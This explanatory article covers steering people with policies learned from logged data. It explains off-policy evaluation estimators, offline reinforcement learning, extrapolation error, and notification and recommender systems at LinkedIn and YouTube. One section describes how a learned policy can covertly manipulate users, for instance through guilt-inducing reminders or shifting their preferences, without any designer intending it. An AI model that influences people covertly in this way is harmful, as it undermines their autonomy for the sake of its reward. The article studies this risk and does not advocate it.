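# Learning to steer people from logged interaction data, and its extrapolation risks

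## What does it mean to learn to steer people from logged data?

Learning to steer people from logged data means using records of how people responded to a system's past actions to find out which actions change their behaviour, and then taking those actions. Recommender systems, advertising platforms, reminder apps and chatbots all keep such records. The methods come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Most uses are mundane, such as deciding when to send a notification, which video to play next or whom to show an advertisement. Safety researchers are interested because the same methods can produce ways of influencing people that no designer had in mind, and because old records may poorly predict what people will do when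 a system starts treating them differently.

### A reminder app and its log

Each evening, a language-learning app might send a learner a cheerful reminder, a guilt-inducing one ("your streak is about to end"), or nothing, and then record whether the learner finishes a lesson within two hours. Each record holds a situation (the learner's language, the length of the streak, the hour), the app's action, and the learner's response. The *log* is the collection of these records, and the *logging policy* is the rule that chose the recorded actions. That rule might be a coin flip, an older algorithm or an employee's hunch, and often nobody has written it down in full. An action's *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy chose it in a given situation. The designers turn the learner's response into a number, the *reward*, such as 1 for a finished lesson and 0 otherwise. A *target policy*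 is a new rule they want to evaluate or train from the log.

The language-learning company Duolingo runs an app much like this one. According to Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme*, the company used to pick reminders at random from a pool of pre-written messages, and it studied the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Duolingo Research has released the log, which records each reminder's template and whether the user "converted" within two hours.

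Even this log had gaps. Some messages make sense only on a Monday, and others only to a learner who has bet on keeping a streak, so the log has no case of the betting message going to a learner without a bet. That combination lies outside the log's *support*, the situations and actions that the log covers often enough to learn from, and any guess about it is *extrapolation*. The log also made messages written for learners with very long streaks look more effective than they were, because those learners complete a lesson whatever the app sends them. Streak length is a *confounder* here, a factor that influenced both the logged action and the person's response. Duolingo handled this by comparing each message only with others that went to the same type of learner, which works when the log contains the confounding factor.

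### Predicting behaviour and changing it

Suppose that Ana finishes a lesson on 90 evenings in 100 without a reminder and on 92 with one, while Ben manages 20 without and 40 with. A model that predicts who will practise after a reminder puts Ana first, and it is right. But the reminder does ten times as much for Ben. Statisticians write $Y(1)$ for what a person would do if the app acted and $Y(0)$ for what the same person would do if it did not. The average effect among people with recorded features $X$ is then

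$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X\,].$$

Nobody observes both quantities for one person on one evening, which is why effects are so much harder to learn than predictions.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses courts, hospitals and housing offices that rank people by predicted risk and give help or supervision in that order. It contrasts this with ranking people by how much the help would affect them. The two rankings can differ a lot. For example, a learner who has abandoned Spanish for good has the highest risk of not practising, but no reminder will change that. The problem gets worse when several actions are available. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that predicting the outcome identifies the most valuable action only when a single decisive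 action exists.

In practice, a model that was only meant to predict can sometimes steer people quite well. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) describes an advertising case in which an ordinary decision tree, which only predicted conversions, was better at identifying the people most influenced by the ad than a tree built to estimate effects, even though the second tree had more than six times as much training data. Effects are often small and noisy, so a biased prediction that varies less can work better than an unbiased estimate that varies more, provided that the people likely to convert are also the ones the ad influences.

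*Steering* means choosing actions because of the change they are expected to cause in what a person does, believes or wants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a way to separate it from plain learning. Their starting point is that predictions about people alter what people do: a video that a model expects a visitor to like gets a prominent place, and the visitor clicks on it partly for that reason. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, $\theta$ a candidate to replace it, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that people generate once $\theta$ is running. The candidate's error after it goes live is

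$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

A company can shrink the first term by learning, which means fitting people better as they are, and the bracket by steering, which means pushing people towards behaviour that suits the model. *Performative Power* (2022) associates learning with training on historical data, and steering with randomised experiments or an explicit model of people's reactions. The reminder app's log does not fit this division neatly. It is historical data, but it records what the app did as well as what learners did, so a designer can use it to estimate how learners would have responded to other messages, and can then steer them without running a new experiment.

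### One message or many

Duolingo began with *bandit* algorithms, which choose repeatedly from the same set of options and gradually favour whichever has worked best. A reminder that works well the first time works less well once the novelty has gone, but a standard bandit doesn't account for which reminders a learner has already seen. Duolingo therefore had to add a penalty for those the learner had seen recently.

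The professional network LinkedIn ran into a larger version of the problem, which Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, describe. LinkedIn's older rule estimated the chance of a visit with and without a notification and sent one when

$$\frac{P(\text{visit} \mid \text{send}) - P(\text{visit} \mid \text{not send})}{P(\text{visit} \mid \text{not send})} > \tau.$$

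Using the figures above, Ana would score about 0.02 and Ben would score 1. With the threshold $\tau$ at zero, the system would send a notification whenever it expected any gain, which the LinkedIn team thought would almost certainly annoy users and reduce their visits in the long run. A higher threshold holds some messages back for a better moment, but engineers had to test values on live users to find the right one, which typically took one to three weeks.

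Reinforcement learning puts the future into the objective. At each step the system has a *state* (unseen notifications, time since the last visit, messages received in the past week), takes an *action* (send or wait), and collects a reward $r$ if the user visits before the next step. The policy should maximise the total

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later visits count. The expected total after taking a given action in a given state is that action's *Q-value*. Waiting can now have the higher Q-value even when sending would bring a visit tonight. In a week-long live test, LinkedIn's learned policy served 3.49% fewer notifications than the old rule, and user sessions rose by 0.30%. A week says little about habits that form over months, as the team acknowledged.

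Later systems are more elaborate. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor at LinkedIn, trained on one week of partly randomised records from 2% of users. The successor raised sessions by a further 0.72% over an earlier offline method. The system in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) also plans when to next consider notifying a user, and weighs active days against the risk that people switch notifications off.

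Long-run objectives affect more than efficiency, because they can reward a system for changing the people it interacts with. A learner who has received a guilt-inducing message every night for a month will have changed in some respects since she installed the app. She may have muted the messages, or she may now feel uneasy whenever her streak is in danger and practise without any prompt. Training on total reward counts the muting as a loss and the unease as a gain. A *preference shift* has occurred if the messages have changed what she wants, and not just what she does tonight.

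### Steering and manipulation

Sending learners reminders they asked for is steering, but hardly anyone would object to it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort the objectionable cases by incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people when doing so would raise its reward in training. One can look for such an incentive by drawing a graph of causes and effects and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through some feature of the person. In the reminder app, one such path runs from message to guilt to lesson to reward. A system with this incentive may still never learn to influence people if it has too little data or training. Longer horizons give a system more ways to influence people. For example, a recommender might make somebody addicted over many steps, though it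 can't in a single step.

*Intent* here means the system's intent, not its designer's. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about a machine's mind and does not relieve designers of responsibility. The criterion excludes accidents, such as a nasty message that the app sent during random exploration. One definition that they review, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and could not expect a better result from any of them under its own model of the world. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value seems to come close to meeting this definition. This is hard to check because such a policy's model of the world is usually implicit, and researchers have not agreed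 on a test.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if people know and agree, and coercion if they know and do not agree. Many deployed systems may already be covert in this sense because hardly anyone understands them. The learner knows that she got a reminder, but not that the app chose guilt-inducing wording and sent it at nine in the evening because people like her tend to give in to it.

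*Harm* is the most contested criterion. Under one proposal, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off without it, but for a recommender it is unclear whether the alternative should be random videos, a competitor's app, or no app at all. Some researchers avoid the question by classing all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would count a tutoring program as manipulative, since its whole purpose is to influence students by ordering maths exercises so that they learn more.

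A learned policy can meet all four criteria without any designer intending it. The incentive comes from the reward and the training set-up, the intent from optimisation, the covertness from complexity, and the harm from what happens to people. Definitions that require a deliberate manipulator fit such cases less well. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as the deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy, and contrasts this process with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. It is hard to say what "deliberate" means for a rule learned by counting finished lessons.

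The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques that have the "objective or effect" of materially distorting behaviour, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, though the guidelines are non-binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The ban covers only techniques that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so it would be unlikely to cover a pushy lesson reminder.

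### Why designers work from logs

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy for sequences of actions from a fixed log, with no new interaction during training. Hospitals and sales teams, for example, already have records of what their staff did and how it turned out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains why learning by trying actions on people is often impractical. No clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, and a sales chatbot that learned by trial and error would need to practise on more live customers than a company could provide. LinkedIn chose offline reinforcement learning so that users would not have to put up with bad policies while the system explored.

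Robots can also be trained in simulation. Doing the same for systems that steer people would require a *user model*, which is fitted to data to predict what a person will do next and can stand in for people during training. Good user models are rare. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people have too many cognitive biases for anyone to write them all down as rules.

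Recent evidence on using language models as substitutes for people is discouraging. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human users, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The models tested are no longer the newest, but outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

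The people in that study played customers with goals assigned by the researchers, whereas *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and users of a Chinese matchmaking service, who had their own money at stake. Chen gave a language model each real conversation up to some point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with what the customer had written. The simulation was nearly exact for people who went on to buy. For those who did not, it made them look interested, with resistance in 13.5% of simulated messages compared with 25.1% of real ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were weighing the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Training against such a simulator would teach a sales agent that pressure works far better than it does. The data come from one company, but the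 error appeared with two families of models, and telling the simulator it could lose interest did little to fix it.

A log at least contains real people, but relying on one carries two risks. The first is extrapolation. A target policy is useful only if it acts differently from the logging policy, but the more it differs, the more it depends on extrapolation. Training tends to make this worse because it favours actions that the model overvalues. In a LinkedIn simulation, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies with different settings on the same partly randomised log, and only 38 earned more reward than the policy that produced it. The second risk is that a confounder makes an action look better or worse than it is. Liu, Raji and colleagues give the example of a judge whose decisions depend partly on a defendant's demeanour, which no file records. In the reminder app, an employee might save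 the guilt-inducing message for learners who have complained of losing interest. The message would then seem to drive people away, and if the complaints were missing from the log, the designer could not detect the mistake from the log. More records from the same logging policy would solve neither problem, because they would still lack the messages that the app never sends and the complaints that it never stores.

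## How can a log show what people would have done under a different action?

Each record in a log contains a person's response only to the action that the logging policy chose. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate how well a target policy would have done instead. This is easiest when the logging policy chose actions at random with known probabilities.

### Weighting the responses

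Suppose the reminder app has two messages, A and B. One evening it sent A to 800 of 1,000 learners, picked at random, and 80 of them finished a lesson. The other 200 received B, and 40 finished. The designers want to know how many would have finished if everyone had received B.

Chance alone decided who got B, so the 200 learners who got it should resemble the full 1,000. B's propensity was 0.2, so each response to B counts as 1/0.2 = 5 responses. The 40 responses therefore count as 200, and the estimated response rate for "always send B" is 200/1,000 = 20%.

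This method is *inverse propensity weighting*. Let $x_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ be the situation, action and reward in record $i$, $\beta(a \mid x)$ the propensity, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the probability with which the target policy would choose the same action. The estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i .$$

For "always send B", the weight is 5 on every record of B and 0 on every record of A. For a policy that chooses between the messages by a fair coin toss, the weight is 2.5 on records of B and 0.625 on records of A, and the estimate is 15%.

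Dividing 40 by 200 would have been enough in this example, but weighting becomes necessary when the propensity depends on the situation. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example of a company that places an advertisement below either a video or an image. The company's log covers 400 users. Half of them like videos, and those users were more likely to see the advertisement below a video.

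| Placement | Clicks, users who like videos | Clicks, users who dislike videos | Raw average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below a video | 10% of 150 | 2% of 50 | 8% | 6% |
| Below an image | 12% of 50 | 4% of 150 | 6% | 8% |

The image did better with both groups, but the video has the higher raw average because its audience was more receptive. Weighting reverses the order. A click below a video counts 1/0.75 if the user likes videos and 1/0.25 if not. The result is fragile. Ye and colleagues point out that if four of the 50 users in the top right cell had clicked, rather than one, the wrong placement would have come out ahead after weighting. The correction also requires the log to record who likes videos, because weighting cannot adjust for an unrecorded cause.

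Small propensities make the estimates much less stable. If the app had sent B with a propensity of 0.01, about ten learners would have received it and each response would count 100 times. One extra learner finishing a lesson would move the estimate by ten percentage points. If the app had never sent B, its propensity would be zero and there would be no responses to weight, so B's effect could not be estimated. A program that summed over the matching records without checking for this case would report 0%, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that B does not work.

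### Fitting a model of responses

The *direct method* avoids weights. One fits a model $\hat q(x, a)$ that predicts the response to each action in each situation, and then averages its predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x_i)\, \hat q(x_i, a).$$

A single response has little effect on a model fitted to many records, so these estimates vary much less. The model also gives estimates for every action, including actions outside the log's support, where it is extrapolating and its output does not indicate this.

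The direct method's weakness is bias. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the model is fitted without regard to the target policy, so it may be most accurate in the cases that matter least for evaluating that policy. The reminder app's model would be fitted mainly to the 800 records of A. Suppose it predicts a 15% response to B when the true rate is 20%. The direct method then reports 15%, and if the model is too simple to fit the real pattern, a larger log will not correct the error.

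Weighting gives a biased estimate when the propensities are wrong. If the designers use 0.25 for B's propensity when it was really 0.2, each response counts four times instead of five, and the estimate falls from 20% to 16%.

### Combining the two

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted responses to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

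The faulty model above gives a starting estimate of 15%. It predicted 30 responses among the 200 learners who received B, but 40 responded. Each of the ten extra responses counts five times, which adds 50 responses per 1,000 learners, or five percentage points, and brings the estimate to the correct 20%.

If the propensity is wrong as well, at 0.25, the correction adds only four points and the estimate is 19%. This is still closer than the direct method's 15% or the 16% from weighting. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of the two errors,

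$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\delta]\big|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's error and $\delta$ is one minus the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. Here the product is −0.05 × 0.2, or minus one point. If either error is zero, the bias disappears, which explains the name.

The estimator helps less with variance. A model can predict that 20% of learners will respond, but not which ones, and the weights magnify that remaining randomness as before. In the example, even a perfect model would cut the standard error only from about 3.1 points to 2.8. With a propensity of 0.01, one extra response would still move the estimate by ten points. When Dudík and colleagues estimated average visits to a web portal from biased samples, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was 13.6% lower than that of weighting alone. They also tested the methods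 on artificial logs made from nine public classification datasets. The direct method, using a simple linear model, gave estimates of error rates that were off by 6 to 28 percentage points, while the other two methods had almost no bias. These tests used exact propensities, which are seldom known for a company's log.

### Clipping large weights

A common way to stabilise the estimates is *clipping*, which replaces every weight above some limit $\lambda$ with $\lambda$. If B had a propensity of 0.01 and the limit were 50, one extra response would move the estimate by five points instead of ten. But every response to B would also count for half of what it should, so if B's true response rate were 20%, the estimate would average 10% and B would look no better than A. When rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower an estimate, and it lowers it most for policies that favour actions the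 old system rarely took, so it biases comparisons towards policies that resemble the old system.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Saito, Udagawa and colleagues, 2021) describes several alternatives. Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of possible rewards. Plain weighting can give estimates outside that range. For example, if 12 learners happened to receive B at a propensity of 0.01 and 11 responded, the estimated response rate would be 110%. Switch-DR uses the doubly robust formula where weights are moderate and the model alone where they are large. This makes the estimate steadier, but for rarely sent messages it again depends entirely on the model.

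### Sequences of actions

Reminder apps contact people every evening, and the weights multiply across evenings. Suppose the app sent B with probability 0.2 each evening and a designer wants to evaluate "always send B" over ten evenings. The chance that a learner received B on all ten is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Even a company with a hundred million learners would find only about ten such records, each with a weight of nearly ten million.

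One can do somewhat better by noticing that a lesson on the third evening cannot depend on a message sent on the seventh. Each reward then needs only the weights up to its own step:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k^{i} \mid s_k^{i})}{\beta(a_k^{i} \mid s_k^{i})}\right) r_t^{i},$$

where $i$ numbers the learners and $s$ is the state. For the third evening, 0.8% of records still match "always send B", which is enough in a large log. For the tenth evening, nothing has improved.

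This also does not help when the only reward comes at the end, as when patients or students rate a whole course of treatment or teaching. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to divide each final rating among the steps that led to it. The parts must add up to the rating, and similar situations should receive similar parts. In tests with Parkinson's patients receiving neurostimulation and students using a tutoring system, this made existing estimators more accurate. The division is a guess, because nobody asked the participants to rate each step.

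The direct method extends to sequences by fitting Q-values. *Fitted Q evaluation* begins with a rough guess and repeatedly refits it until

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ the action that the target policy would take there. No weights multiply, so long sequences do not make the variance explode. The price is that an error in the value of one state spreads to all the states that lead to it. A doubly robust version adds weighted corrections to the Q-values, but it needs the multiplied weights to do so.

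### YouTube's correction

The same weights can be used to train a policy as well as evaluate one. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube did this in a system that selects candidates from millions of videos for a separate model to rank. REINFORCE is a training algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. It is designed to learn from actions chosen by the policy being trained, but YouTube's log came from a mixture of earlier recommenders.

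In a small simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the log contains the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without weights to correct for this imbalance, training converges on a policy that shows each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log. The best item (10 × 1) therefore appears only as often as the worst (1 × 10), and both appear less often than the items in between. With the weights, training converges on the best item.

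For a whole session, the exact weight would multiply the ratios for the current recommendation and all later ones, as well as a ratio for how often each policy reaches the current state. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation:

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\nabla J$ is the direction in which training adjusts the policy and $R_t$ is the reward collected over the next 4 to 10 hours. The shortcut introduces some bias in return for much lower variance. They also capped the ratio at $e^3$, or about 20.

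YouTube had no record of the propensities. The team did not control all the earlier recommenders, and some always made the same choice in a given situation. The team therefore trained part of the network to predict which video the mixture of recommenders would choose. If one recommender always picks a cooking video for a certain kind of user and another always picks football, the mixture appears to choose at random. Treating the choice as random is reasonable as long as the recommender a user got had nothing to do with how that user would respond.

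A further adjustment deals with pages that show many videos at once. The standard correction tends to put nearly all the probability on the single best video, which wastes the other places on the page. A video with probability $\pi$ appears at least once in $K$ independent draws with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Training on that quantity multiplies each update by

$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}.$$

With $K = 16$, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks and about 0.6 for one that it picks with 20% probability. Training therefore soon stops promoting a video that is already likely to appear, which leaves room for other videos.

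Chen and colleagues tested each change on live traffic:

| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomised recommendations | Training without them | +0.07% | not reported |
| Standard correction | No correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, $K = 16$ | Standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Cap raised from about 20 to about 148 | Top-K system with the lower cap | −0.52% | not reported |

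The standard correction also nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently selected videos. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions against adding these gains together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The number of videos viewed rose 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. That seems generous, because viewing time was roughly flat and people may have been giving up on videos sooner. The tests did not examine whether the system changed what its users wanted. They do show that clipping can be worth its bias in practice, since loosening the cap made the recommender worse.

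More recent work keeps more of the exact weight. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender on a public log and kept the ratios for several successive recommendations. This gave a higher estimated reward than keeping only one ratio. The estimates relied on propensities and a user model learned from logged data, so the result is less convincing than a live test would be.

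### When the estimates are reliable

To check an estimate, somebody has to run the target policy on real people. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) could check its estimates because the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN had run two policies side by side for a week, one that recommended items at random and one that used a bandit algorithm. The paper used the bandit's log to estimate the random policy's click rate, then compared the estimate with the real rate.

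With 300,000 records from the campaign covering all items, the best method was a doubly robust estimator that shrinks large weights. Its typical error was 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the direct method, and the true click rate was 0.35%. With only 10,000 records, the direct method did best in the separate men's and women's campaigns, though none of the estimators did well. In the men's campaign, its typical error of 0.30 points was too large to show which policy was better, since the two policies' real click rates (0.51% and 0.67%) were only 0.16 points apart.

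The best estimator's error also varied about fourfold depending on how strongly it shrank its weights, and an automatic tuning procedure chose a setting with an error about 30% above the lowest. Saito and colleagues note that most papers test an estimator with one group of settings and one target policy, so a method that performs best in a paper may do poorly on another company's log. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) lists high variance, badly calibrated confidence intervals, and conclusions that depend on the choice of estimator among the field's known limitations.

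For sequences, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found that none was best overall. The most successful, a hybrid of weighting and fitted Q evaluation, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of conditions. Weighting was less accurate on long sequences, as expected, but a large difference between the two policies could increase its errors even more. In one comparison, lengthening the sequence made errors ten times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them a hundred times larger.

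Their results, together with those from ZOZOTOWN, suggest rough guidance. Weighting is a reasonable choice when the propensities are known, the sequences are short and the target policy stays close to the logging policy. The direct method is often better when there is little data or the propensities have to be estimated, provided the model can represent how people respond. Doubly robust methods do best with plenty of data, and they help most when the model is badly wrong but the propensities are good. In a long racing game where rewards were hard to attribute to particular actions, no direct method convincingly beat using the average reward in the log as the estimate, which ignores the target policy.

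Applying this guidance is difficult because a designer usually cannot tell from the log how wrong a model is. Ordinary predictions can be checked against records set aside for testing. A Q-value predicts the total reward under a policy that nobody has run, so those records contain no totals to compare it with. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why it is also unreliable to choose the model with the smallest squared gap between each Q-value and the next reward plus the next Q-value. Chance events widen this gap as well as model errors, and do so more for some models than for others, so a wrong model can score better than the right one. The paper's alternative compares the candidate models in pairs, checking whether one model's gaps are related to the places where it disagrees with another. This method performed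 about as well as or better than an earlier tournament method, but the tests used simulated control tasks such as a hopping robot, not records of people.

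## Why do learned policies fail when they leave the data?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do, while training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate. A policy can score highest because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and the model's errors are largest where the log has the fewest records. Training therefore tends to move a policy away from the data and towards the actions where the model's errors are largest.

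### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose the reminder app's designers have written ten new messages, and a model fitted to older messages predicts the response rate for each. Each would actually get a 10% response rate. The predictions are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the designers send the message with the highest prediction, that prediction will be about 14.6% on average, while the actual response rate will be 10%.

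Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. None of the ten predictions is biased on its own, and the bias comes entirely from picking the largest. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their table of the expected gap when all the options are equally good. The gap is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For the ten messages here, that is 4.6 points, and for 30 messages it would be about six.

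The proof is short. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the one that is truly best. Option $i$ has at least as high an estimate as $j$ and at most as high a true value, so

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j .$$

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the expected disappointment on the left cannot be negative, however the errors are distributed.

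The gap is smaller when the options really differ. With three messages whose true rates are 7%, 10% and 13%, the same errors exaggerate the winner's rate by only about 0.7 points, and the designers pick the right message 73% of the time. Errors shared by all the options also matter less, because raising every prediction equally does not change the choice.

If all ten messages are equally good, the designers are disappointed but lose nothing. They can end up with a worse message when the model's predictions are much more accurate for some options than for others. Suppose one of the ten is an old message that gets 12%, a rate known precisely from the log, and the other nine are untried and would each get 10%. The highest of the nine uncertain predictions is 14.4% on average. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, it exceeds 12% about 93 times in 100, and each time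 the designers would replace their best message with a worse one.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior expectation. If earlier experience suggests that messages typically differ from an average of 10% by about one point, a prediction with a three-point error should move the designers' expectation only a tenth of the way toward the predicted value, from 10% to about 10.5%. This works if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) notes that no unbiased estimator of the best option's value exists, so designers can't avoid the question by using one.

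### How Q-learning compounds the error

Q-learning trains a policy by repeatedly moving each Q-value towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Fitted Q evaluation uses the action that the target policy would take in the next state. Q-learning uses the action with the highest Q-value there, so it picks an overestimate at every step and then treats it as data for the step before.

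Overestimates add up when the app chooses among ten messages like those above each evening for a week and later lessons count in full ($\gamma = 1$). On the seventh evening, the message with the highest estimate seems to be worth 0.146 lessons but is worth 0.10. The update carries the 0.146 back to the sixth evening, where choosing the highest of ten new estimates adds another 0.046 of error. Once the updates reach the first evening, the learned value of the week is 1.02 lessons, while the true value is 0.70.

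The inflated values also affect which situations the policy tries to bring about. If few learners in the log have gone two weeks without a reminder, the model's guesses about how learners would respond after such a gap are erratic, and the highest of those guesses is probably too high. Withholding reminders for two weeks can then look worthwhile only because the log contains so little data on what happens afterwards.

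Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error* and trace it to three causes: the log may not contain the action, it may contain too few outcomes of the action to show what usually follows, or the model may fit the common records well at the expense of the situations that the new policy would produce. A system that learns from a fixed log can't correct these errors by trying the overrated action and seeing the result, as a system that learns by acting soon does.

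Fujimoto and colleagues showed this with a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In one test, they trained two copies of the same algorithm at the same time on the same records. One copy controlled the robot that produced the records, and the other, which only learned from them, did much worse in every trial. In another test, the records contained a million steps of expert behaviour. An algorithm trained on them soon began selecting actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

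One common safeguard is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest of their estimates. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how much this method still overestimates a policy's value. On one dataset from a hopping task, the estimate from two networks was 26 trillion above the policy's actual return, and the estimate from 20 networks was still 885,000 too high.

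*Extrapolation error* occurs even when a policy has only a few actions to choose from, although there is far more room for extrapolation when a robot can apply any amount of force to each joint than when a system chooses among a few messages. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested methods on Atari video games, using logs from a single policy, and the existing methods did worse than that policy.

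### Three ways to stay near the data

*Pessimism* means training a policy to assume low value where the log gives little evidence. Researchers have built it into Q-learning in several ways.

The method of Fujimoto and colleagues, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), limits the choice in the next state to actions that the log contains there. With $\mathcal{B}$ for the log, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a').$$

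If an action always had the same result in the same state, BCQ, which restricts Q-learning to actions found in the log, would be guaranteed to match or beat the logging policy from any starting point in the log. People don't respond that consistently. Exact situations also rarely recur, so the practical version trains a second model to generate actions like those in the log. It draws several, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. With a single draw and no adjustment, this is imitation. With many draws and large adjustments, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. In one test, the log came from an expert whose actions were replaced with random ones 30% of the time and had noise added the rest of the time. BCQ did far better than this noisy expert, while imitation did poorly.

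Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced, leaves all the actions available but lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar ones. It minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the logging policy and $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. The second term is the usual fit to the data. The first pushes down actions with high Q-values and pushes up actions in proportion to how often the log contains them. A message that the app never sent gets only the downward push. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the learned value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The proof covers simple models and some neural networks, and in the hopping tests CQL's estimates were indeed 7 to 43 below the truth.

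CQL's largest gains came from logs that mixed several policies, as most companies' logs do. On a log from a hopping task that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5, while the best other method scored 11.1.

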